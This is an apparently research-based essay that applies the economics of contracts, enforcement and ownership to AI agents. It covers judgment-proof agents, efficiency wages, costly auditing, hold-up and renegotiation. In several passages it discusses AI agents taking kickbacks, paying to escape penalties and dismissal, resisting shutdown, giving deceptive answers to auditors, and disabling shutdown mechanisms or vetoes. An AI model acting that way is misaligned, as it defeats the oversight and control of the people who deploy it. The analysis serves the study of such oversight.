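An AI agent legally owns nothing, so a court has nothing to take from it. Its operator can still restrict it, shut it down or retrain it, but how much this penalizes the agent depends on its goals. If its only goal is to complete its current order, it loses nothing when the operator shuts it down afterwards.

The law can penalize people instead. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), a developer may be liable for a defective product, and a firm that uses the agent may be liable for supervising it badly or for whatever it does on the job, as employers are for their staff. Each kind of liability gives the developer or the firm a reason to be careful. But Gabison and Xian note that when one agent directs a team of others, holding only the directing agent liable does nothing to improve the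 rest.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that holding people liable will be enough. The responsible person may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof, and even a careful owner can't watch every decision an agent makes. They want the law to sanction AI agents directly as well, which requires deciding what counts as one agent.

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds, or give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat twins who don't care about each other as two agents and twins who share their aims as one.

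Penalties can also be too small when an AI has many copies. If a hundred copies of the purchasing agent all want the same thing, shutting down the guilty one removes only 1% of their capacity, so the firm would have to sanction all hundred. If each copy cares only about its own orders, sanctioning all of them for one copy's offense would work badly, because a copy that expects to be punished for the others' misconduct has less reason to avoid misconduct itself.

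It is hard to tell which kind of copies a firm has. Arbel and colleagues think tests suggest that some models care about their copies. In these tests, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they read in the prompt that no other copy existed. This is weak evidence, because the prompt also drew attention to the models' survival.

Changes to an agent cause a similar problem. By the time anyone discovers the misconduct, the operator may have retrained the agent or rewritten its instructions, and a copy made for one short task may no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask how much an agent can change before it becomes a different one. A sanction on the successor can deter the original agent only if that agent cares, when it decides whether to misbehave, about what will happen to its successor.

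Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold property, including computing power, and others could sue it. Only an AI with the A-corp's digital certificate could dispose of its assets, so the AIs in charge would have good reason to share it only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that shared it carelessly would tend to run out of money and disappear. A court could fine an A-corp without working out which copy of an AI had done the damage.

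This would provide assets to seize, but a fine still couldn't take more than the A-corp owned, and its owners might keep it poor. An A-corp with 50 in its account is as judgment-proof as a person with 50. Richer A-corps would have more to lose, but also more to spend on avoiding penalties.

### Escaping the penalty

Legal scholars have often used "judgment-proof" both for people who can't pay and for people whom nobody can catch. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing the two. The difference matters for AI agents because giving an agent property to lose helps only if someone can take it away.

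Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. Heavier fines encourage this spending, which is socially wasteful. The largest possible fine is therefore not always the best one, contrary to the simplest version of Becker's argument.

Offenders may also be able to influence the people who impose the penalty. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003), private parties can subvert any method of law enforcement if they pay enough. Lawsuits may be easier to subvert than regulation, especially as companies grow, and Glaeser and Shleifer explain the growth of American business regulation in the early twentieth century as an efficient response to this problem. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that regulators can be subverted too,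 so neither method is better in every case.

Suppose the purchasing agent, once caught, can escape the penalty F by paying a cost k. It will do so whenever k is less than F, so the effective penalty is the smaller of the two. With a penalty of 1,000 and an escape cost of 20, the effective penalty is 20. The firm catches the agent half the time, so a kickback costs the agent 10 on average and brings it 50. Raising the penalty to 1 million would leave the effective penalty at 20.

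### Making the job worth keeping

The firm can also threaten to dismiss the agent, but dismissal hurts only if the agent is earning a rent. Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that governments pay their enforcers enough to make corruption irrational. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to ordinary workers in 1984. In their model, employers pay more than they need to fill the job, so that workers have something to lose if they are caught shirking. Economists call this higher pay an *efficiency wage*.

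Let R be the total rent the agent would lose by being dismissed. Misconduct now costs it the effective penalty plus R whenever the firm catches it. It will behave if

q × (effective penalty + R) ≥ g

so the smallest rent that works is

R = g / q − effective penalty

or zero if the penalty is enough by itself. With a gain of 50 and a detection probability of one half, g / q is 100. The table shows how the rent depends on the cost of escape when the official penalty is 1,000.

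| Cost of escape (k) | Effective penalty | Rent needed (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

A fall in the cost of escape from 1,000 to 100 changes neither the agent's behavior nor what the firm has to pay. Below 100, the required rent rises by as much as the cost of escape falls. A firm that judged its penalties by results would see no misconduct as the cost fell to 100, and might conclude that the penalties were working well. This is another reason to doubt that people will promptly notice when enforcement weakens. The cost of escape may fall as AI agents become more capable, unless the people guarding against them improve at the same pace.

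The exact rent depends on when the agent pays for its escape. If it has to prepare in advance, it pays the 20 whether or not the firm catches it, and the required rent falls from 80 to 60. The firm therefore benefits when escape requires advance preparation, even if the cost of escape stays the same.

Rare detection becomes very expensive when the agent can escape the penalty. If the firm catches only one kickback in twenty, an enforceable penalty of 1,000 is just enough to deter a kickback worth 50. If the agent can escape that penalty by spending 20, the firm has to offer a rent of 980 to deter the same kickback. Becker's cheap combination of rare detection and heavy punishment works only if the offender bears the punishment.

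The firm has to pay a rent to every agent that behaves well, whereas nobody pays a fine that deters everyone. The firm can save money if it already pays a rent for another reason. In the hidden-effort model, the agent earned a rent of 12.5 on each deal. If it expects seven more deals and gives them the same weight as present ones, it has 87.5 to lose, which is more than the 80 required. But an agent that knows a newer model will replace it after the next deal has only 12.5 to lose.

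Copies weaken the threat of dismissal. If the firm dismisses one copy and gives the job to another with the same goals, the rent still goes toward those goals, so the dismissed agent loses nothing that matters to them. For dismissal to work as a penalty, the firm would have to replace every copy with a different system.

A rent also fails to deter an agent that can avoid dismissal. Dismissing an AI agent means cutting off its access and computing power. Suppose the agent could keep both by paying 30, on top of the 20 it pays to escape the penalty. It then loses at most 50 if caught, so its expected loss is at most 25, which is less than the 50 it gains from the kickback. A rent of 80 or even 8,000 would not change this, because the agent would pay the 30 and keep the rent. If a single escape costing 20 avoids both the penalty and dismissal, the agent's expected loss is only 10.

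At that point the firm has to change something other than pay. It could lower the gain from misconduct by letting the agent handle only small orders, or it could make escape harder. Better detection would help less. In the example with escape costs of 20 and 30, even certain detection would only just deter the agent. If a single escape costing 20 avoided every penalty, certain detection wouldn't be enough.

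### When checking is costly

Checking costs the firm money, though the kickback example has so far treated detection as free. That cost can use up all the gains from delegation. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who can pay for a second opinion on an agent's work, such as a human review of AI-written code that has passed a basic test.

In the simplest example, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free test gives the same result either way, so the principal must pay 1 for a review to tell whether the work is good. If she reviews the work and pays the agent 1 when it is good, she spends 2 to get something worth 2. Her best possible payoff is therefore zero, even though good work is worth 1 more to her than it costs the agent.

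She does better if she can promise to review at random. If she reviews one job in ten and pays 10 whenever the review finds good work, the agent's average pay is the same, but she spends only 0.1 on reviews, which leaves her 0.9. Reviewing one job in a hundred and paying 100 leaves her 0.99. There is no best contract, because she can always make the reviews rarer and the prize larger. This is Becker's argument with a prize in place of the penalty, and it applies to a judgment-proof agent because such an agent can receive a large prize even though it can't pay a large fine.

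Garbuz and colleagues regard such contracts as impractical because the prize would eventually exceed any real budget, and even a slightly risk-averse agent would turn the job down. So they also consider contracts in which a review can only reduce the agent's pay or leave it unchanged. In the simple example, this brings the principal's best payoff back to zero. If she reviews half the jobs, she has to pay 2 for every job that doesn't fail a review and loses 0.5 on average.

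Random reviews can still help a little under such rules. In another of their examples, the principal's total cost is 6.6 if she reviews every job with a certain test result, and 6.375 if she reviews 62.5% of those jobs at random. They also prove that finding the best contract can be computationally intractable when the agent has many possible actions. The principal has to review enough kinds of results to catch every form of bad work, because the agent will choose any form she can't detect.

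The reviewer may also need a reason to review. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to two AI models in training, a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to challenge the answers. The solver gets extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer but is penalized if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer but loses some reward for each audit and a further amount for each false alarm.

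In the simplest form of the model, neither side can gain by changing its behavior when

share of answers audited = temptation / penalty

share of honest answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

where the penalty is the gap between what the solver gets for an honest answer and for a dishonest one that an audit exposes. If the temptation is 1 and the penalty is 2, the auditor checks half the answers. If the catch reward is 10, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2, the solver is honest 75% of the time.

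Doubling the penalty cuts auditing to a quarter of the answers, and the solver still answers honestly 75% of the time. A heavier penalty would make the solver more honest if auditing stayed the same, but the auditor would then find less to catch and check less often. To get more honesty, the designer has to reward the auditor more for catches or reduce the resources each audit takes. If the penalty is capped below what the solver gains from a wrong answer, the solver gives wrong answers even when the auditor checks every one.

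Agarwal and colleagues point out that models in training may not settle at this balance, so they adjust the rewards as training goes on. They tested the method on programming problems with two copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds, a program chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair had been doing.

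Wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses, including refusals. The share ended at about 60% or slightly higher with fixed rewards or when the solver was trained alone. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, it was 56.8%, compared with 84% for a pair trained with a simple fixed reward. However, the solver declined to answer much more often. It solved fewer of those 400 problems than the fixed-reward solver, and it scored lower than the original model on the researchers' measure of value, which gives some credit for declining.

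Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The results still support the idea that a monitor's incentives need as much attention as those of the agent it monitors. They provide little evidence about evasion, because the penalty was a change to the solver's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the solver could not prevent it.

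### What the option to refuse protects

An informed principal can lose no more than the gains from delegating, even if the agent is judgment-proof, expensive to check and able to escape dismissal. Suppose the firm knows that preventing kickbacks takes a rent of 80 and that kickbacks would cost it 200. If delegation would otherwise gain it 100, it pays the rent and keeps 20. If delegation would gain it only 60, it does the purchasing itself and gets its no-contract payoff. If kickbacks would cost it only 30, it does best to tolerate them. The firm's loss is the smallest of the rent, the harm from misconduct and the gain it forgoes by not delegating, so the loss is bounded even when no penalty or rent can deter the agent.

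This requires the firm to know what escape would cost the agent. If the firm believes the cost is 1,000 when it is 20, it will pay no rent, delegate the purchasing and lose 200 to kickbacks, more than the 100 it hoped to gain. The firm must also still be free to refuse when it learns the true cost.

The option to refuse doesn't protect outsiders, who have no contract to turn down. The firm with $10 million in assets expected to gain $700,000 from its agent. If the agent has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $20 million. But the firm, like its agent, is judgment-proof here. It can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is about $100,000 and it goes ahead.

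Governments can require such firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that both can improve decisions about whether to take a risk and how much care to take, though an asset requirement may also shut out poorer firms whose activities would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it can't. An insurer would therefore need to observe how well a firm supervises its AI agents, which is difficult if the agents can hide what they do.

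## Who holds the residual control rights, and why it matters

Once a firm has spent money reorganizing its business around an AI agent, the option to refuse the agent is worth much less. The agent can then use gaps in the contract to extract better terms. Economists call this exploitation of the firm's dependence *hold-up*. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the *property-rights theory* of the firm, which explains what hold-up costs and how ownership can reduce it.

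### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), explains the theory with a power plant that burns coal from the mine next door. The two sign a long-term contract that sets the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to describe them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn, and nothing in the contract stops the mine from supplying it. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but bringing coal from another mine could be very expensive, so the mine next door can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal.

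The mine's owner has this power because someone has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) calls this right a *residual right of control* and more or less defines ownership by it. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to have one.

The plant's owners can foresee hold-up even though they can't foresee the ash. They may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport, which wastes money but keeps them independent. Or they can buy the mine, which makes it safe to build next door because they can order its manager to dig low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses.

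Buying the mine has a drawback too. Suppose the mine's manager used to own it and thinks of a cheaper way to run it. As the owner, she could have made the change and kept the gains, but now she needs permission from the plant's owner, who can demand a share. Expecting this, she puts less effort into finding improvements. The plant's owner would like to promise to interfere only when it helps, but nobody can write that promise into a contract, because residual rights cover the decisions that the parties couldn't specify in advance.

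Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investments matter more. Grossman and Hart note that it is easy to construct examples where the wrong choice causes an "extremely large" loss. In their model, the two sides always reach an efficient bargain once the ash has appeared, so all the waste comes earlier, when a side invests too little because it fears losing the returns.

### What anticipated hold-up costs

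Suppose the machine-parts firm can hand over its purchasing one product line at a time. For each line it has to clean up its records and retrain its staff, and it can't get that money back. Each line it hands over creates a value a of 20 (amounts are in thousands of dollars). The easy lines come first, and handing over i lines costs i² / 2 in total. Later the agent bargains over the value and takes a share s, which leaves

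firm's payoff = (1 − s) × a × i − i² / 2

The firm stops when the next line would cost as much as the firm's share of its value, so it hands over (1 − s) × a lines.

| Agent's share (s) | Lines handed over | Value created | Cost | Firm's payoff | Agent's payoff | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 81% |

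The largest possible surplus is a² / 2, or 200. Hold-up reduces it by a fraction s², and the firm's payoff is (1 − s)² × a² / 2. The agent gets less with a 90% share than with a 50% share because the firm invests so little. An agent with a 90% share would therefore gain from a binding promise to take no more than half.

As the agent's share, s, rises, the firm's payoff approaches zero but never goes below it, so the firm still has the $10 million it owned beforehand. The welfare-loss ratio is 1 / (1 − s²), which is 1.33 when s is 0.5 and 5.3 when s is 0.9, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1. Hold-up that the firm anticipates can therefore destroy nearly all the gains from delegating.

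Unexpected hold-up is worse. If the firm expected to keep all the value, it would hand over all 20 lines at a cost of 200. If the agent then took 90% of the value, the firm would be left with 40, making it 160 worse off than if it had never delegated. The firm still can't lose more than the 200 it spent, provided the agent can withhold only the new value and can't damage the rest of the business.

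Between people, an advance payment can repair some of the harm. When s is 0.5, handing over all 20 lines would cost the firm 50 and bring the agent an extra 100, so both would gain if the agent paid the firm 75 to do so. Hart notes that such a deal requires a contract that can specify the investment. The number of product lines can be written into a contract, but how carefully the staff clean up the records hardly can. The deal is also impossible if the agent has no money.

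### Owners and people nobody can replace

How much of the value an investor has to give up depends partly on how many others can block the deal. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset, and illustrate it with a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a visiting tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon and expects a third of the value, or 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, since other skippers are available. The chef then expects half the value, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

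The tycoon makes no investment here but is still a better owner than the skipper. The tycoon is the only possible customer and already has to agree to any deal, so making the tycoon the owner doesn't add another person who can block it. Hart and Moore prove that, in their model, anyone who is indispensable to an asset should own it.

Indispensable people have bargaining power even if they own nothing. If only the present manager could run the coal mine, the plant's owner would gain little from buying it, because the manager could demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal. Hart and Moore find that when everyone is indispensable, it makes no difference who owns what.

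The machine-parts firm gets into this position if only its AI agent knows which suppliers deliver on time. Hart and Moore's result, taken literally, would then favor making the agent the owner of the purchasing system. But they maximize total surplus, including the agent's share, and assume everyone can pay for ownership up front. A firm that gave ownership to an agent with no money would get nothing for it. It would do better to keep supplier records that another system could use, so the agent never becomes indispensable.

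Control can also change hands when things go badly. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a manager without money needs an investor. The manager enjoys running the company and may want to keep it going when its assets would be worth more elsewhere. It is often best to give the manager control in good times and the investor control in bad times. Venture capital contracts often work this way, for example by giving the investor control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A firm could similarly let an AI agent place large orders, and take back that power if late deliveries pass a limit. Someone other than the agent would have to count the late deliveries.

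### Whether a clever contract could replace ownership

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenge the theory's foundations by arguing that people who can't describe future events can still write an optimal contract if they can estimate the likely payoffs. The property-rights models already assume that people can make such estimates, since the power plant's owner knows roughly what hold-up will cost. The parties could therefore agree to fill in the details later, under rules that make lying unprofitable.

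Hart explains how such rules might work. Suppose the mine's pay depends on its cost of digging low-ash coal, which both sides know but no court can check. The true cost is 60, and the manager announces 80. The plant can challenge her and say 60. She then pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply the coal at 70. If she refuses the offer, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. She would refuse if her cost were 80, but since it is 60 she accepts, which shows that she lied, and the plant collects her fine. Expecting this, the manager tells the truth from the start. The contract can then reward her for cutting costs just as ownership would.

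According to Maskin and Tirole, the result holds if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, or if they dislike risk. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) adds that a theory of complete contracts may also explain authority and ownership. *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin, 2002) calls the literature's ideas about ownership valuable and objects only to their theoretical foundations.

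Hart and Moore responded with *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), whose formal model restores the case for ownership if both sides are indifferent to risk, can't use third parties and can always renegotiate. Hart admits he isn't very comfortable with these assumptions, and now relies on a more practical reply. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of nobody who had used the kind of contract it describes, and concluded that people aren't fully rational.

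In Hart and Moore's later work, a contract shapes what each side regards as fair, and people who feel shortchanged do worse work without breaking its terms. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this in laboratory experiments. Buyers chose either a fixed price or a range from which they would later pick a price. Fixed prices were more profitable because sellers often retaliated when a buyer could have paid more and didn't.

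Hart's practical reply may not apply to AI agents, which might calculate as carefully as Maskin and Tirole assume and needn't resent a low offer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that AI agents may also be able to respond to one another's source code, which would allow commitments that people can't make. But the scheme with the coal costs works only if someone can collect the fine, and an agent with nothing to forfeit has little to lose by announcing 80. So even if a contract of this kind can replace ownership, it still needs enforcement.

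### Which assets give control over an AI agent

The property-rights theory is about machines, buildings and other non-human assets, because nobody can own a worker. For an AI agent, the assets that matter most are these:

| Asset | What its holder can decide |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether to copy, retrain or replace the agent |
| Computing hardware | Whether the agent runs, and in how many copies |
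| Credentials | Which accounts, files and payments the agent can reach |
| Data and records | Whether another system could take over the work |
| Shutdown mechanism | Whether and when the agent stops |

A firm that dismisses a human buyer keeps her office and files but loses her skill. An AI agent's skill is in its weights, which the owner keeps after shutting the agent down. The owner can also restart the agent from a version saved before the trouble began, or run the same negotiation a thousand times to see what the agent does, which no employer can do with a worker. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can, in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences freely and copy an improvement to every agent in a firm.

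However, Hadfield and Koh stress that machine learning leaves an agent's goals opaque, so someone who owns the weights and retrains the agent still can't be sure what it wants afterwards. Replacing the agent with a copy that has the same goals doesn't protect the owner against hold-up either, just as threatening to replace it with such a copy doesn't work as a threat of dismissal.

Many firms rent their agents from a provider and don't own the weights. Hart and Moore say that the main difference between owning a business and buying from it is that an owner can dismiss individual workers, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole business. If the machine-parts firm rents its agent, it can cancel the service, but it can't keep the model and drop the provider. The provider can raise its prices or retire the model after the firm has reorganized around it.

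The provider also decides how to do whatever the contract doesn't specify. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument about private prisons. Prison contracts are detailed but don't fully specify the quality of guards, so an operator can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified ones. An AI provider could likewise save money on supervising its agents if its contracts with customers specify little about supervision.

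Hart and Moore also show that assets which are useless apart should have a single owner. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, the tycoon would have to bargain with both. Weights and the only hardware that can run them are a similar pair. For the same reason, Hart and Moore advise against giving more than one person a veto over an asset. A security engineer might instead require two people to approve before an agent receives administrator access. In the model, a second veto is only a hindrance because nobody can take an asset without permission.

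### Legal rights and effective control

A principal can own all these assets and still make few of the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision), which depends on who has the information. Suppose a manager may veto any of the 500 orders that an AI agent places each day but has time to look into only ten. In practice the agent decides the other 490. It also strongly influences the decisions on those ten if it writes the summaries that the manager reads.

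Aghion and Tirole conclude that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but the superior loses control. How much real authority a subordinate has depends partly on how overloaded the superior is and how urgent the decisions are. Both factors are likely to give AI agents more real authority, because they can work much faster than the people supervising them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on this model in discussing future AI systems that might resist correction. An agent has less reason to learn about its environment if it expects a well-informed principal to overrule it. The principal may therefore get better work by staying uninformed, because her promise not to interfere is then believable. That can be sensible with a trusted employee, but with an AI agent whose goals are uncertain, she would give up the information she needs to decide when to switch it off. It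 may also be up to the agent whether to share that information.

They suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for human input might be evidence of good goals, because a badly aligned agent loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one does. But they concede that counting requests wouldn't be enough and that the content of the requests would matter too, because a badly aligned agent could ask only about matters on which it already agreed with people.

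A manager who lacks information about an order can still look into it and veto it if she dislikes it. An agent that disabled her veto would take away her right to cancel orders, which is a different and more serious problem than a lack of information.

### Selling the firm to the agent

If an agent's decisions matter much more than the principal's, the property-rights theory suggests selling the business to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as advice about what to reward. An owner cares about everything that affects the value of the business, so designers might give an AI system a similarly broad objective. A system that tags photos on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and employee retention as well as for accurate tags, and penalized for bad publicity. They cite Google's tagging software, which labeled Black people as gorillas.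 That mistake probably hurt the company on all these measures, but a reward for accurate tags alone might not have reflected how serious it was.

Giving an AI system a broader reward is only partly like selling it the business. A buyer pays for the business and then bears its losses, whatever her goals are. An AI system given a broader reward does neither. The reward is an attempt to change the system's goals, and if it fails, a principal who has also given the system an owner's freedom is worse off than before.

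Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who warned that rewarding only the measurable results of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers for test scores, for example, encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Designers of a self-driving car may similarly need to reward speed less if they also want the car to cooperate with other drivers, which is harder to measure.

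### Users, agents and platforms

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies property-rights theory to a current dispute over whether people may let AI agents operate their accounts on shopping and messaging platforms, with the conflict between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as one example. In the model, the user sets up workflows, the agent's provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform invests in its infrastructure and security. The three then bargain over the value they created. The agent may harm the platform or other people, but this risk falls as the provider invests more.

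If the platform can ban agents, the user and the provider need its consent to create any value together. They expect to lose much of that value in bargaining with the platform, so they invest less. If users have a protected right to delegate, both invest more, but the provider still ignores part of the harm to others. Zhang and Xu therefore propose *certified delegation*, under which a platform must admit any authorized agent that meets a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

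Zhang and Xu compare the three rules using illustrative numbers. The loss, as a share of the best achievable welfare, is 19.5% when the platform decides, 17.5% when the user decides and 9.5% with certification. (Recalculating the losses from their reported investments gives about 21%, 20% and 12%, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) Moving the right from the platform to the user makes little difference in this example. Certification does better mainly because the standard raises the provider's investment from 1.08 to 1.96. But the provider wouldn't choose to invest that much on its own, and Zhang and Xu say that a subsidy or some other inducement might be needed, so certification alone might not reduce the loss to 9.5%.

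In this model, the company that provides the agent bargains on the agent's side. The AI system has no goals of its own and can't enter a platform that refuses it.

### Control is fixed before the bargaining starts

The older models also assume that control stays where the parties put it. Hart and Moore state in a footnote that the parties can enforce any control structure they agree on, and they rule out secret transfers of assets. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership excludes rights taken by force, and their model contains no force. They also assume that an owner can always find someone to carry out her decisions and that no subordinate can refuse.

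In these models, bargaining determines how the parties divide the gains and whether an owner uses her rights in a particular way, but never who has those rights. The manager of the coal mine can ask for a raise, but she can't make herself the owner by changing the locks. An AI agent that can change the firm's passwords or disable the shutdown mechanism can do something very similar. The limit on the firm's loss in the product-line example would no longer hold.

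## Renegotiation and threats once the principal depends on the agent

An AI agent can get better terms without taking control of enforcement, just by asking for them when refusing would hurt the principal more than giving in. Economists have studied this problem most closely in loans, where a borrower who has already spent the lender's money is in much the same position as an agent whose principal has already reorganized around it.

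### How a borrower reopens a loan

Hart gives an example in his Nobel lecture. A project costs 100 today and will yield 120 in two periods. The manager has no money, so she borrows the 100 and promises to repay it at the end. Halfway through, she threatens to leave unless the investor reduces the debt. The project is worthless without her, but if she stays, they have 120 to divide. With equal bargaining power each gets 60, so the debt falls from 100 to 60. An investor who foresees this won't lend, and a project that would have created 20 of value never starts.

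The example illustrates a model in Hart and Moore (1994), *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*. Its premise, as Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) put it in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*, is that nobody can legally agree to enslave himself to a firm in exchange for financing. If the manager quits, the investor can take only the project's physical assets. According to the working-paper version, Hart and Moore (1991), forbidding the manager to propose new terms in the loan contract wouldn't help, because a manager who has already lost everything the investor can seize risks nothing by ignoring the ban.

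Collateral helps if it is valuable enough. In the model, if the project's equipment has another use, the investor gets either half of what the project would still produce (60 here) or the equipment's value elsewhere, whichever is larger. Equipment worth 40 makes no difference, because the investor wouldn't sell it for 40 when bargaining brings 60. If the equipment is worth 80, the manager can't push the debt below 80. The investor can safely lend the full 100 only if the equipment will still be worth at least 100 when the manager makes her threat.

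The manager can also make believable promises over short periods. If the project earns 10 in each period and the equipment has no other use, she can agree to hand over 8 of this period's 10, since the investor can seize the money if she refuses to pay at the end of the period. She can't believably promise 8 from the next period, because when it begins she would threaten to quit and bargain the payment down to 5.

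### Losing control on default

In Hart and Moore (1998), *Default and Renegotiation*, the manager can pocket the project's income but can't take its assets, and she doesn't threaten to leave. She stays in control as long as she makes the agreed payments. If she misses one, control passes to the investor, who can sell the assets or agree to new terms. She pays because she wants to keep assets that will earn her more income later.

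Hart uses a numerical example to show how far this works. The assets will produce 100 in the next period and then be worthless. If the manager owes 120 now, she does better to keep the 120 and lose the assets. If she owes 80, keeping the assets is worth the payment. But if the investor could sell the assets for only 60, she can default anyway and bargain the debt down to about 60. Economists call this *strategic default*, when a borrower could pay but chooses not to.

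Now suppose she owes 80 and has only 40. The investor can sell the assets for 60, though they would produce 100 if she kept them. Both would gain if she kept them and paid him out of next period's income. But he won't believe a promise to pay later, because by then the assets will be worthless and he will have nothing to threaten her with. So he sells, and the extra 40 the assets would have produced is lost.

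The waste is smaller if the investor can sell the assets in parts. Under Hart and Moore's formulas, a manager who can make a final offer hands over her 40 and sells a third of the assets to raise the other 20, which wastes about 13. If the investor makes the final offer, he takes her 40 and sells 60% of the assets, which wastes 24.

A firm may have to shut down a useful AI agent for the same reason, if it can't trust the agent to share later gains. The investor has leverage only because the borrower can't divert the assets, as Hart and Moore acknowledge in a footnote.

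### Renegotiating after the work is done

A principal may want to reopen the contract too. Suppose the purchasing agent has chosen a supplier for two years, and nobody will know how good the choice was until the end of that period. A careful choice turns out well with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.5. Unlike the agent in the hidden-effort model, this one dislikes risk. Its satisfaction is the square root of its pay (in thousands of dollars), minus 10 if it works carefully or 6 if it works carelessly.

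The cheapest contract that gets careful work pays 121 if the choice turns out well and 1 if it doesn't, or 109 on average. Once the agent has done the work, the risk no longer motivates it. A guaranteed payment of 100 would satisfy the agent just as well and save the firm 9 on average, so both would prefer a guaranteed payment slightly above 100. But an agent that expects this offer has no reason to work carefully, since it will get the same payment either way.

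Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, prove that a principal in this position can never be certain of getting high effort. If she were certain, she would offer the safe payment, and the agent, expecting this, would be careless. The agent therefore has to be careless often enough to make her hesitate to offer it, because a careless agent would also accept and be overpaid. By the formula in their working paper, the agent in this example works carefully at most 73% of the time if it earns no rent. With these preferences, the firm could raise that share by paying a rent.

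The problem disappears if the agent is indifferent to risk, as Fudenberg and Tirole note, since there is then nothing to insure. Ma and Matthews found that the agent may also still work carefully if only the agent can propose new terms, because asking for a safe payment suggests carelessness. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, shows that a single offer from the principal, in any round, brings the problem back, and that it can get worse when nobody knows how many rounds remain. A firm that pays for delayed results may therefore gain by making the payment automatic and beyond its own control.

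An experiment with AI agents shows how much depends on whether the parties can reopen a contract. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol trade in 1,440 games under five sets of rules. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 (some games used triple these amounts). Under one set of rules, the buyer could then buy at $15,000 or not at all. The buyer gained from buying only if the seller had adapted the product, so adapting was profitable, and every seller did it.

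Under another set of rules, the buyer could decline the option and make a new offer. No seller adapted. The sellers were right to expect low offers. When Yao and colleagues asked buyer models separately, none offered more than $1,000 for an adapted product worth $22,000. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with the same structure had been more trusting, adapting in 67.2% of pairs when the buyer could renegotiate and 90.9% when the buyer couldn't.

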